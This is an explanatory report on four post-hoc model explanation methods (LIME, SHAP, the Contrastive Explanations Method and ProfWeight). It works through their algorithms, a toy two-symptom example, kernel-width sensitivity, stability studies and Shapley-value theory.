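# LIME, SHAP, the Contrastive Explanations Method and ProfWeight: four ways to explain a trained model

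## What does it mean to explain a model after it has been trained?

A machine-learning model turns an input, such as a loan application or a brain scan, into a prediction. A computer finds the rule for doing this by fitting it to past examples, and in many of the most accurate models the rule is too large for a person to read. Post-hoc explanation techniques use a separate procedure to make such a model understandable after training. Four of these techniques, all dating from 2016 to 2018, are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), the Contrastive Explanations Method (CEM) and ProfWeight. LIME and SHAP have since become the two most widely adopted post-hoc methods, according to *From XAI to Stories* (2026), a study of explanations written by language models. CEM and ProfWeight came out of IBM Research.

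### What people want to know

Suppose a model predicts that a patient has the flu. A doctor who sees only the prediction must accept or reject it without knowing the reasons behind it. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) imagine also giving the doctor a short list of reasons: sneezing and headache count towards flu, and the lack of fatigue counts against it. The doctor can use medical knowledge to judge whether these reasons are good, even without understanding the model. The list can also expose a bad model. In one case that Ribeiro and colleagues cite, the patient's ID number happened to correlate strongly with the diagnosis in both the training data and the data set aside for checking. A model that relied on the ID would pass the usual accuracy test and then fail on new patients. The problem would be hard to detect from the predictions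 alone, but easy to see in a list of reasons with "patient ID" near the top.

Different people want different things from an explanation. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) points out that a doctor may get more from seeing similar past cases, while a rejected loan applicant wants the main reasons and some idea of how to reverse the decision. A regulator cares about the system as a whole, and a developer wants to find where the model is unsure in order to improve it.

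Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 34 researchers and practitioners what they had used explanations for, allowing more than one answer. Twenty said understanding patterns in their data, twenty said enhancing trust, eighteen said debugging a model, and only three said complying with regulations. Enhancing trust is a slightly odd goal, since a good explanation of the patient-ID model should reduce trust in that model.

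### Why the model is not its own explanation

A simple enough model can be explained without a special technique. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP, Lundberg and Lee (2017) observe that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. For example, if a bank scores applicants by adding points for income and subtracting points for debt, those points explain each applicant's score.

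The same approach fails for a deep neural network, which passes its input through many layers of arithmetic, and for a tree ensemble, which combines the answers of many decision trees. The owner of a forest of a thousand trees can print them all, and a patient reader could follow any one from top to bottom, but nobody can hold all thousand in mind and see why their combined answer was "flu". Size alone is enough to cause this problem. Ribeiro and colleagues note that even a weighted sum stops being understandable when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, although anyone can inspect each weight.

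Sometimes it is better to train a small model in the first place. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO to predict who would repay a home-equity credit line. An IBM team entered a model consisting of two rules with three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, against about 74% for the best model of any kind. Losing about two points of accuracy for a model this simple looks reasonable. Moshkovitz and colleagues also prefer interpretable models where feasible, but they say that many modern models, including large language models, have no known version that is interpretable by design. For those, post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

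### Features, scores and access

A *feature* is one piece of the input, such as a word, a patch of an image, or a column in a table. People can't always read the features a model works with. A text classifier, for example, may convert each word into a long list of numbers, so Ribeiro and colleagues' explanations refer instead to whether each word is present or absent. A *feature attribution* method gives each feature a number meant to measure its contribution to one prediction.

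The model usually outputs a *prediction score*. A classifier computes one score, often a probability, for each *class*, or category it can choose from, and predicts the class with the highest score. The score can change without changing the predicted class. For example, an applicant's estimated chance of repaying might drop from 95% to 60%, and the model would still predict "will repay". LIME and SHAP explain the score, while CEM explains the predicted class.

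A *local* explanation describes why a model made a single prediction, and a *global* one describes how the whole model behaves. Having one does not give you the other. For example, debt might decide most of a bank's loan applications but play no part in the rejection of someone who has none. A *surrogate model* is a simple model that approximates a complex one, either near one input or across all inputs.

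Explanation methods also differ in how much access to the model they need. With *black-box access*, the user can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. With *white-box access*, the user can also inspect the model's internals, such as the layers of a neural network or its gradients. A gradient measures how fast a score would change if each input value changed slightly.

### Faithful or merely convincing

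An explanation can look right and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Faithfulness* is how accurately it reflects how the model reached its prediction. They give the example of a second program that learns from explanations written by humans, then writes a paragraph for each of the model's decisions. These paragraphs may read very well, but nothing in the program's training ties them to what the model did.

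Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. That seems right, because a strange explanation at least makes the judge wary.

Users also can't tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model just by looking at it. Anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation wouldn't need one. And an explanation that looks silly may accurately describe a silly model, as in the patient ID example.

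No explanation simpler than the model can be completely faithful, because it leaves something out and so will disagree with the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness and find out for which tasks and inputs a method is faithful enough to use. How to measure faithfulness remains unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls it an open validation problem, because nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the indirect tests researchers use rest on different assumptions. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) found that even when a model's true feature importances are known, post-hoc scores only estimate them.

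People who use explanations do not always check that they are faithful to the model. Of the 34 people Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 24 had used feature attribution, but eight had either not checked faithfulness at all or had assumed it. Most chose their method for ease of use, and ten cited rigorous research behind it. The sample is small, and people who like explanations may have been more likely to respond, so actual practice could well be worse.

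### Where the four methods belong

In 2019 IBM released AI Explainability 360, an open-source toolkit of explanation methods, with a taxonomy to help people choose among them. Arya and colleagues laid out the taxonomy as a small decision tree. Its questions are whether the user wants to understand the data or the model, whether they want to explain one prediction or the model's overall behaviour, and whether the model is readable as it stands or needs a post-hoc method. The tree then divides local post-hoc methods, which explain one prediction, into those that point to features and those that point to similar examples. It divides global post-hoc methods, which explain overall behaviour, into surrogates and visualisations.

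They illustrate it with a bank that wants to keep its complicated process for approving loans, and three people who have questions.

- A loan officer wants to check the model's recommendation to approve an applicant named Alice. She would gain confidence from seeing similar people whom the bank also approved, so the tree leads to ProtoDash, a method that retrieves such examples.
- Bob, whose application the bank rejected, wants to know why and what he could change. His question is local and concerns his own profile. The tree leads to CEM.
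- A bank executive doesn't much care about Alice or Bob, and wants assurance that the model generally relies on sensible factors. That calls for a global surrogate, and the natural choice in the toolkit is ProfWeight.

LIME, SHAP and CEM are all local, post-hoc and feature-based, so they sit on the same branch of the tree, and a user can't choose between them from the tree alone. This wasn't a problem in 2019, when the toolkit included CEM but not the other two. *AI Explainability 360* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2020) describes their addition in the second release. Arya and colleagues (2022) describe a finer division that came from work with a financial institution, whose data scientists wrote down the questions they needed answered. ProfWeight was among the methods for finding which features matter to the model in general, LIME and SHAP were for finding which features drove a particular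 decision, and CEM was for finding the smallest change that would alter that decision.

These are different questions, and a correct answer to one can mislead somebody who was asking another. The factor that weighed most heavily against Bob need not be part of the smallest change that would get him the loan. What the methods return differs accordingly:

- LIME returns a short list of features with weights, taken from a simple model that it fits to the original model's behaviour near one input.
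- SHAP returns a number for every feature, and these numbers add up to the gap between this prediction and the one to expect if no feature were known.
- CEM returns a *pertinent positive*, a minimal part of the input that is enough by itself to keep the predicted class, and a *pertinent negative*, a minimal addition to the input that would change that class.
- ProfWeight returns a simple model, such as a decision tree, retrained with the help of a neural network.

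CEM's vocabulary comes from medicine. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, which could mean flu or pneumonia. The absence of chills and sputum points to flu, so a list of only the symptoms present would leave out part of the reasoning.

ProfWeight fits this group less well than the other three methods. *AI Explainability 360 v0.3.0*, the toolkit's page on the Python software index PyPI, lists it as the only global post-hoc method. But *Improving Simple Models with Confidence Profiles* (Dhurandhar, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2018) presents it mainly as a way to make simple models more accurate, and a more accurate simple model doesn't obviously explain the complex one.

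It has become common to start from the user's question, as the taxonomy does. A technical specification on explainability from ISO (2025), the international standards body, describes methods for meeting the objectives of various stakeholders, including industry and policy makers. Alice's loan officer and Bob are easy to tell apart, but *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025), which borrows from IBM's taxonomy, cites interviews that found stakeholders don't always fall into clearly distinct groups. A loan officer, for example, may well ask all three of the bank's questions.

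### What each method needs

Often the choice depends on access as much as on the question.

| Method | What it needs from the original model | Needs labelled data? | Type of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Outputs | No | Black-box |
| Kernel SHAP | Outputs | No | Black-box |
| CEM (original version) | Outputs and gradients | No | White-box |
| ProfWeight | Outputs of internal layers | Yes | White-box |

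Labelled data here means examples with known correct answers, such as past loans marked as repaid or not. SHAP is a family of procedures, so the table lists a specific one, Kernel SHAP, which works on any model. Others, such as Deep SHAP for neural networks, run faster by using knowledge of the model's structure.

A bank that rents its model from another company, and can only send in applications and get scores back, can use LIME or Kernel SHAP but not ProfWeight or the original CEM. The original CEM also can't explain a decision tree, even for the tree's owner, because a tree's output changes in jumps and provides no useful gradient. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (Dhurandhar, Pedapati and colleagues, 2019) introduced a successor that removes both restrictions by estimating gradients from repeated queries to the model.

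### A model small enough to check

The four methods are easier to compare on a model simple enough for anyone to understand. Lundberg and Lee use a sickness score that depends on only two symptoms, fever and cough. The score is 0 for a patient with neither symptom, 5 for a patient with just one, and 2 for a patient with both. CEM explains classes, so this report adds a cut-off to their example and counts a patient as "urgent" when the score is at least 4.

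| Fever | Cough | Score | Urgent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 | No |
| Yes | No | 5 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | 2 | No |

It is medically absurd that a second symptom makes the patient less urgent, but that also makes this model a useful test case. Fever raises the score by 5 in a patient without a cough and lowers it by 3 in a patient with one, so fever has no single effect. Large models have many interactions like this, where the effect of one feature depends on another, and they have too many cases to list. Here the table is the whole model, so anyone can check an explanation against it. The patient to keep in mind is the one in the last row, who has both symptoms, a score of 2 and no urgent flag.

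## How does LIME explain a single prediction?

LIME assumes that a complicated model behaves simply near any one input, just as a curve looks almost straight if you zoom in far enough. For example, a model with millions of parameters may respond to small changes in one loan application much as a simple points system would. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's score for each copy, and explains the prediction with a weighted sum fitted to the results.

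### The algorithm

Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "atheism" and "Christianity", and someone wants to know why it put one post under atheism. The procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues goes as follows:

1. List the distinct words in the post and write a 1 next to each, meaning "present". For a photograph, list *superpixels* (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) instead of words.
2. Make an altered copy of the list by choosing at random how many words to keep, and then which ones. Write a 0 next to the rest. Repeat this thousands of times.
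3. Turn each list back into an input that the model can read, here the post without the missing words, and record the model's score for atheism. For a photograph, grey out the missing superpixels.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original, so that a post missing two words counts for more than one missing forty.
5. Choose K words with Lasso, a kind of regression that pushes the influence of weaker features to exactly zero. The user sets K, and Ribeiro and colleagues usually used 10.
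6. Using only those K words, find the weighted sum that comes closest to the model's scores, with the nearest copies counting most.

LIME outputs K numbers called coefficients, one per word. They are separate from the weights on the copies. A word with a positive coefficient raises the score for atheism in the fitted sum, and a word with a negative one lowers it.

In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

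Here x is the input, f is the model and ξ(x) is the explanation. G is a family of simple models, and "argmin" selects the g in G that minimizes the bracket. L measures how badly g matches f near x, where πₓ defines "near", and Ω measures how complicated g is. Ribeiro and colleagues take G to be the weighted sums and make Ω infinite for any sum with more than K features, so an explanation can use at most K features. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so they use Lasso to approximate the selection.

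The mismatch L is a weighted sum of squared errors over all the copies:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each copy, z′ is the list of ones and zeros and z is the corresponding real input. The weight πₓ(z) equals exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is a distance and σ is the *kernel width*. The weights fall off quickly with distance when σ is small, so only very similar copies matter, but a large σ lets distant copies count almost as much as near ones.

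Each explanation takes many queries to the model. In 2016, using 5,000 copies to explain one prediction of a thousand-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes.

Tables need an extra step, because an income can't simply be present or absent. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) explains that the standard software divides each column into four bins with equal numbers of people in them. A copy gets a 1 for income if its income falls in the same bin as the applicant's. The explanation then refers to a range, such as "income between 30,000 and 45,000". Two applicants who share every bin therefore get the same explanation, apart from random noise, even if the model gives them quite different scores.

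### Choosing which predictions to read

A person can learn little about the whole model from one explanation and doesn't have time to read thousands. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added SP-LIME (SP stands for "submodular pick"), which selects a small, varied set of predictions to inspect.

The person decides how many explanations to read. SP-LIME runs LIME on every available input and gives each feature an importance. For text, this is the square root of the sum of the feature's absolute coefficients across all the explanations. SP-LIME then looks for the set of explanations whose features have the greatest total importance. Each feature counts only once, even if several of the chosen explanations contain it, so a second post with the same explanatory words adds nothing.

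Checking every possible set is infeasible for a large collection, so SP-LIME builds the set one explanation at a time, always adding the one that adds the most importance from features not yet covered. A known theorem guarantees that this reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. The guarantee applies only to how well the set covers the features in LIME's explanations, not to whether those explanations are right. Ribeiro and colleagues left photographs for later work because a superpixel in one picture has no obvious counterpart in another.

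### The experiments of 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they could already interpret. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words, then used LIME to pick ten words to explain each prediction. On average, LIME recovered over 90% of the words the model had used. This is a good result, but the test was fairly easy because the models were simple and the measure ignores whether LIME's coefficients had the right size or sign.

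In a more realistic case, the newsgroup classifier was right on 94% of the posts that Ribeiro and colleagues had held back for testing. But LIME's explanation of one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. On a new collection of web pages about atheism and Christianity, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

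A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many of these words, did worse on the held-back posts (88.6%) and better on the web pages (69.0%). Anyone choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong classifier. Crowd workers who compared explanations of the two were good at picking the better one, especially when SP-LIME had chosen the examples. In another experiment, workers with no training in machine learning deleted suspicious words from the worse classifier over three rounds. Each final version took just under eleven minutes of work and did much better on the web pages.

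In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier at first. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

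The researchers planted this flaw on purpose, and it was obvious enough that almost half the students suspected snow before seeing any explanation. The experiment also had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without an explanation. It shows that LIME can help people notice an obvious fault if they know what a fault looks like. Whether LIME also exposes subtler faults is a question for later user studies.

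### The patient with both symptoms

The two-symptom score is small enough to work out LIME's answer by hand. The patient has a fever and a cough, and her score is 2. There are only four possible copies: the patient as she is, with either symptom removed, and with both removed. LIME can include all four, so chance plays no part. Let d be the number of symptoms removed and s the squared kernel width, so that each copy gets the weight exp(−d/s). Fitting a weighted sum with a constant term gives these results:

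| Squared width s | Weight with one symptom removed | Weight with both removed | Coefficient of each symptom | Fitted score for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited (flat weights) | 1 | 1 | +1 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.51 | +0.34 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.14 | −0.85 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | −2.86 | 2.0 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 2.0 |

The model is the same in every row of the table, but fever appears to make the patient more urgent with a wide kernel and less urgent with a narrow one.

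LIME's coefficient for fever is a weighted average of fever's two effects, −3 in a patient with a cough and +5 in a patient without one. If q is the weight of a copy with one symptom removed, the coefficient is (5q − 3) / (1 + q). Flat weights (q = 1) count both effects equally and give +1. A narrow kernel makes q close to 0, so the coefficient is close to −3, the effect in patients with a cough.

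When q is 0.6 (a squared width of about 1.96), the two effects cancel and both coefficients are exactly zero. A user who chose that setting would conclude that neither symptom matters, even though the model uses only those two symptoms.

For a doctor asking about this patient, −3 is the more useful answer, because curing her fever would raise her score from 2 to 5. But the narrow fit is accurate only for patients similar to her. It gives a patient with no symptoms a score of 8, when the true score is 0. The flat fit misses all four rows by 2 points. It gives our patient a 4 instead of 2, which would have made her urgent.

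### How near is near?

Garreau and von Luxburg found the same reversal in an ordinary non-linear model trained on data about wines, so it is not limited to models that might seem contrived. The sign of a coefficient changed as they varied the kernel width. A user who trusted LIME would have credited the feature with a positive influence at one width and a negative influence at another.

The software's default width for text is 0.25, according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020). For tables, Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as √(0.75d), where d is the number of features. With two features, this corresponds to the row with s = 3 above. Neither default depends on the model, so neither can adapt to how quickly the model's behaviour changes around the input.

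Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a wide kernel, and consider the default width for tables satisfactory. One reason is that very narrow widths drove every coefficient towards zero in their wine experiment. This happens because the software's regression includes a small penalty on large coefficients, which outweighs the data when almost every copy has a negligible weight. My toy calculation has no such penalty, so it wouldn't behave this way. However, a wide kernel makes the explanation less local. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) shows that, at large widths, a superpixel gets a high coefficient when the model's score is much higher on average with that superpixel present, over all the ways of greying out the rest. That is useful, but it describes the model's behaviour on many heavily greyed-out pictures as much as on the original photograph.

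LIME's settings can change its explanation even when the model is itself a weighted sum. In an earlier paper, *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) applied a slightly modified LIME to a model equal to 10 times one feature minus 10 times another. At a kernel width of 1, LIME found both features but gave them coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1, though their true effects were equal in size. At a width of 0.53, the second feature disappeared from the explanation. In *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, they showed that with the standard weights, kernel width does not affect the explanation of such a model, but the number of bins does. For an input in the middle of each feature's range, switching from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

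The theory also shows that, for a weighted-sum model, each LIME coefficient is proportional to the feature's true effect, and a feature the model never uses gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise.

Another setting is how far the copies stray from the original. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, generated data with eight features. The first three divided the data into six regions, and in each region a different trio of features determined the correct label. They trained a random forest on the data and used LIME to explain one prediction from each region. In several regions LIME mostly named the features that separated the regions from one another, and missed the ones that mattered inside. When they made the copies ten times closer to the original in one such region, the right trio appeared. (Their comparison is with the rule that produced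 the data, and the forest may have learned a slightly different one.)

LIME assumes that the model is close to a weighted sum within the neighbourhood its settings define, and that switching features off is a meaningful way to probe the model. The second assumption can fail. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", and no set of superpixels can explain why, because the tone is in all of them. Switching features off can also produce inputs unlike anything the model saw in training.

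### Different runs, different reasons

If a bank runs LIME twice on Bob's rejected application, it may get two different lists of reasons, because the copies are random. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of the method. The bank could get the same list every time by fixing the random seed, the number that determines which copies the computer generates, but this would give it no more reason to believe the list.

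A better remedy is to use more copies. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of copies grows, but a narrow kernel can require a very large number. *Green LIME* points out that many copies land so far from the original that their weight is barely above zero, which wastes the queries made on them. Narrowing the kernel to get a more local explanation therefore also makes the explanation noisier, unless the user runs more queries.

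Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, catalogued more than forty variants of LIME, about half of them aimed at least partly at stability. Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ITL-LIME*, compared several variants on four small sets of health data, using two models for each set. They explained 40 predictions per set, ran each explanation five times, and measured how much the top three features overlapped between runs. They also measured how well the fitted model reproduced the original model's classifications, using the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect match.

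| Method | What it changes | Overlap between runs | Match with the model (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | – | 0.79–0.92 | 0.56–0.81 |
| S-LIME | Uses a statistical test to decide how many copies are enough | 0.94–1.00 | 0.63–0.83 |
| BayLIME | Combines the copies with prior knowledge | 0.95–1.00 | 0.60–0.83 |
| DLIME | Replaces random copies with similar real cases | 1.00 | 0.63–0.85 |
| ITL-LIME | Adds real cases from a larger, related data set | 1.00 | 0.66–0.90 |

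An overlap of 0.79 can mean that about two in five pairs of runs disagree on one of the top three features. That is the rate if runs never differ by more than one feature, because two lists of three that share two have an overlap of 0.5. The variants largely remove this instability, but they improve the match with the model much less. DLIME gave the same top three every time, yet its F1 score on the diabetes data never rose above 0.67.

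Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, found an even wider gap between stability and accuracy. They explained a neural network on eight standard data sets. Ordinary LIME was almost perfectly stable, with an average similarity between runs of 0.98 or more on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. But its weighted sums captured between 24% and 89% of the variation in the network's output. On a data set of California house prices, stability was 0.999 and the share captured was about 30%. A linear fit to a curved surface can come out the same every time because it can't bend to follow the surface.

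These stability figures look much better than those of Raza and colleagues partly because they compare whole sets of coefficients. That is a more lenient test than comparing top-three lists, where a tiny change can swap the third and fourth features. Results for photographs fall in between. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) explained 100 images ten times each and found an average agreement of 0.889 in how LIME ranked the superpixels, where 1 is complete agreement. For tables, *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found SHAP generally more stable than LIME. Kernel SHAP uses much the same regression as LIME, with different weights on the copies.

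Zhang and colleagues trained a forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. LIME consistently named the same features, including race and age, for two defendants, and they concluded from this stability that the explanations were trustworthy. The California result suggests that this conclusion was hasty. They also saw a form of uncertainty in LIME giving sensible words for one newsgroup post and meaningless ones for another. That may be unfair to LIME, since a classifier can rely on sensible words for one prediction and meaningless ones for the next.

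Removing the randomness would still leave errors. Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, show that when a model switches between two formulas, LIME can fail to pick out the features that matter for a given case, even with exact calculations and independent features. For example, a bank might score employees on salary and the self-employed on turnover. Some of the copies of a self-employed applicant describe employees, so salary can get credit for a decision it played no part in.

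A more flexible fitted model helps with some of this. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos replaced the weighted sum with a neural decision tree, which is a decision tree with gradual splits instead of sharp ones. On the California data, the share of variation captured rose from 30% to 96%, and stability fell only to 0.973. The new version fitted better than ordinary LIME on seven of the eight data sets. But it takes more computation, and a tree with gradual splits is harder to read than a list of ten numbers.

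The variants are difficult to rank because there is no standard test. Knab and colleagues also found that about half had no public code, and that many papers compared their variant only with the original LIME. A user can at least check how well an explanation fits the model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested in 2016 that LIME could estimate how well its weighted sum matches the model on the sampled copies, and show that figure next to the explanation. For the California houses, the user would have seen that the fit was poor, even though the list of reasons hardly changed from one run to the next.

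## How does SHAP divide a prediction among the features?

LIME's weighted sum can differ from the model's score. With flat weights, it gave the patient with both symptoms a 4, although the model gave her a 2. SHAP rules out such gaps by dividing the whole difference between a prediction and a chosen starting point among the features. It uses a rule from game theory that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members.

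### The Shapley value

Suppose three people run a restaurant together and want to divide the profit according to what each contributes. If they joined one at a time, each could take the amount by which the profit rose when they joined. These shares would depend on the order, because a second cook adds less than the first, so Shapley's method averages each person's share over every possible order.

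In SHAP, the features are the people and the model's score is the profit. The credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's score when only the features in S are present, so the second bracket is the change in the score when i joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The exclamation mark means a factorial, such as 3! = 3 × 2 × 1. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the score when that feature joins, over all possible orders of the features. Grouping the orders by sets greatly reduces the computation. For example, ten features have 3,628,800 orders but only 1,024 sets.

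### Sharing out a score of 2

For the patient with a fever and a cough, let "no symptoms" be the starting point. There are only two orders:

| Order | Credit to fever | Credit to cough | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fever first | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 |
| Cough first | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 |
| Average | +1 | +1 | 2 |

LIME with a narrow kernel gave each symptom −3. Both methods are correct, but they measure different things. LIME's −3 is the difference between this patient's score and that of a similar patient with only one of the symptoms. SHAP's +1 is each symptom's share of the 2 points that separate her from a patient with no symptoms. Curing her fever would raise her score from 2 to 5 and make her case urgent, but a doctor who read SHAP's +1 as a forecast would expect the score to fall to 1.

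The two values of +1 also don't show the oddest thing about the model, which is how it scores a single symptom. Fever and cough are interchangeable in this model, so each gets half of 2 whatever the score for one symptom alone is. SHAP would still give +1 and +1 if that score were 50 instead of 5, or if the model simply added one point per symptom.

One remedy is to report interactions separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced *SHAP interaction values*, which give each feature a main effect and each pair of features a joint effect. Here they assign +5 to fever, +5 to cough and −8 to the combination. These three values describe the model completely and still add up to 2. The explanation is longer, however, since a model with 100 features has 4,950 pairs.

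### What the uniqueness theorem settles

Lundberg and Lee argue for Shapley values by showing that the alternatives break reasonable rules. They consider *additive* explanations, which consist of a starting value plus one number for each feature present. LIME's weighted sum has this form, and so do the explanations of five other methods they discuss. They want three properties:

- *Local accuracy*: the starting value and the features' numbers add up exactly to the model's score for this input.
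- *Missingness*: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever other features are present, then that feature's number must not fall.

Their theorem states that, once the meaning of "absent" is fixed, only the Shapley values have all three.

As stated, the theorem needs one more condition. Consider the rule "always add fever first", applied to every model. It gives our patient +5 for fever and −3 for cough. The numbers add up to 2, an absent symptom gets zero, and any change to the model that raises fever's contribution in every situation also raises its contribution when it is added first. The rule therefore has all three properties, but it doesn't produce the Shapley values. Requiring *symmetry*, meaning that two features with equal contributions get equal credit, excludes this rule,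 and few people would object to the requirement. Lundberg and Lee listed symmetry as an assumption in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), but their 2017 paper dropped it as redundant.

Even a sensible-looking method can violate consistency. An older heuristic for decision trees follows the input down the tree and credits the change in the average score at each split to the feature that the split uses. Lundberg, Erion and Lee tried it on two small trees that predict the risk of a disease. The first splits on fever and then cough, and gives a risk of 80 for a patient with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. The second adds 10 for anyone with a cough and splits on cough first. Cough therefore matters more in the second tree. But if all four kinds of patient are equally common, the heuristic's credit for cough in a patient with both symptoms falls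 from 40 to 25, because the split on cough has moved up the tree, while the Shapley value rises from 30 to 35.

The theorem doesn't specify what it means for a feature to be absent. If the starting point for the sickness score is the average patient instead of a healthy one, again with all four kinds of patient equally common, the starting score is 3. Our patient is one point below that, so fever and cough now get −0.5 each instead of positive values, even though the model and the patient are the same. Both answers are Shapley values and satisfy the theorem. When features are correlated, there are more ways to define absence, which also give different numbers.

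Once you have decided to give each feature one number, the theorem identifies the best way to do it, but it does not show that an explanation should be additive. For the sickness score, "one symptom is worse than two" is a better explanation than any pair of numbers.

### Kernel SHAP

To compute Shapley values for a model with black-box access, Lundberg and Lee found a way to reuse LIME's regression. Their method, Kernel SHAP, differs mainly in how much each altered copy counts:

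π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

Here k is the number of features still present in the copy, and C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. The regression has no penalty for using many features. If it covers every possible copy, its coefficients are exactly the Shapley values.

When k is 0 or M, the formula divides by zero, so the weight is infinite. The fitted sum must then match the model exactly for the full input and the empty one, which guarantees local accuracy. For the patient with both symptoms, the two coefficients must add up to 2. The other two copies, with one symptom each, have equal weight and a score of 5, so both coefficients should be as close to 5 as that total allows. The best fit is 1 for each, which is the same answer as averaging over the orders.

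LIME's weights shrink steadily as a copy loses features, whereas Kernel SHAP's shrink until about half the features are gone and then grow again. With ten features, a copy that keeps nine has a weight of 0.1, a copy that keeps five has about 0.0014, and a copy that keeps only one has 0.1 again. An almost empty input therefore counts as much as an almost intact one, so SHAP explains a single prediction but is not local in LIME's sense. In Lundberg and Lee's 2016 experiment on a decision tree with ten features, switching between the two sets of weights reversed the direction of some effects.

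The number of copies doubles with each added feature, so thirty features give more than a billion. Kernel SHAP therefore queries a random sample of copies and estimates the rest, which means it can give different numbers on different runs, as LIME can. In the 2017 tests on two decision trees, one using all ten of its features and the other only three of 100, Kernel SHAP reached similar accuracy with fewer queries than the earlier approach of sampling each feature's contribution separately.

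### Faster methods for particular models

With access to the model's internals, you can often compute SHAP values without sampling. The easiest case is a model whose prediction is a weighted sum of the features. If the features are independent, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its actual and average values. Suppose a bank's model adds 2 points for every thousand of income, and the average applicant earns 30,000. Someone earning 40,000 then gets +20 for income. Lundberg and Lee call this method Linear SHAP.

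For decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and Lee developed TreeSHAP, which computes the values exactly. The score for a set of known features can be found by sending the input down the tree. The input takes its usual branch at a split on a known feature, and both branches at a split on an unknown one, each weighted by the share of training examples that went that way. Repeating this for every set would take far too long, so TreeSHAP goes through the tree once and records for each branch what proportion of the sets of each size would reach it. It tracks each size separately because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. For an ensemble that adds up its trees' outputs, TreeSHAP adds up the trees' SHAP values.

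This took 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees, each ten levels deep, and 100 features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) estimates that sampling would have taken far longer on its kidney patient data, which had 333 features and 10,745 visits. Reasonably steady SHAP values would have taken almost two days of processor time, and interaction values more than three years. TreeSHAP also gives the same answer every time, so nobody has to check whether a sample was large enough.

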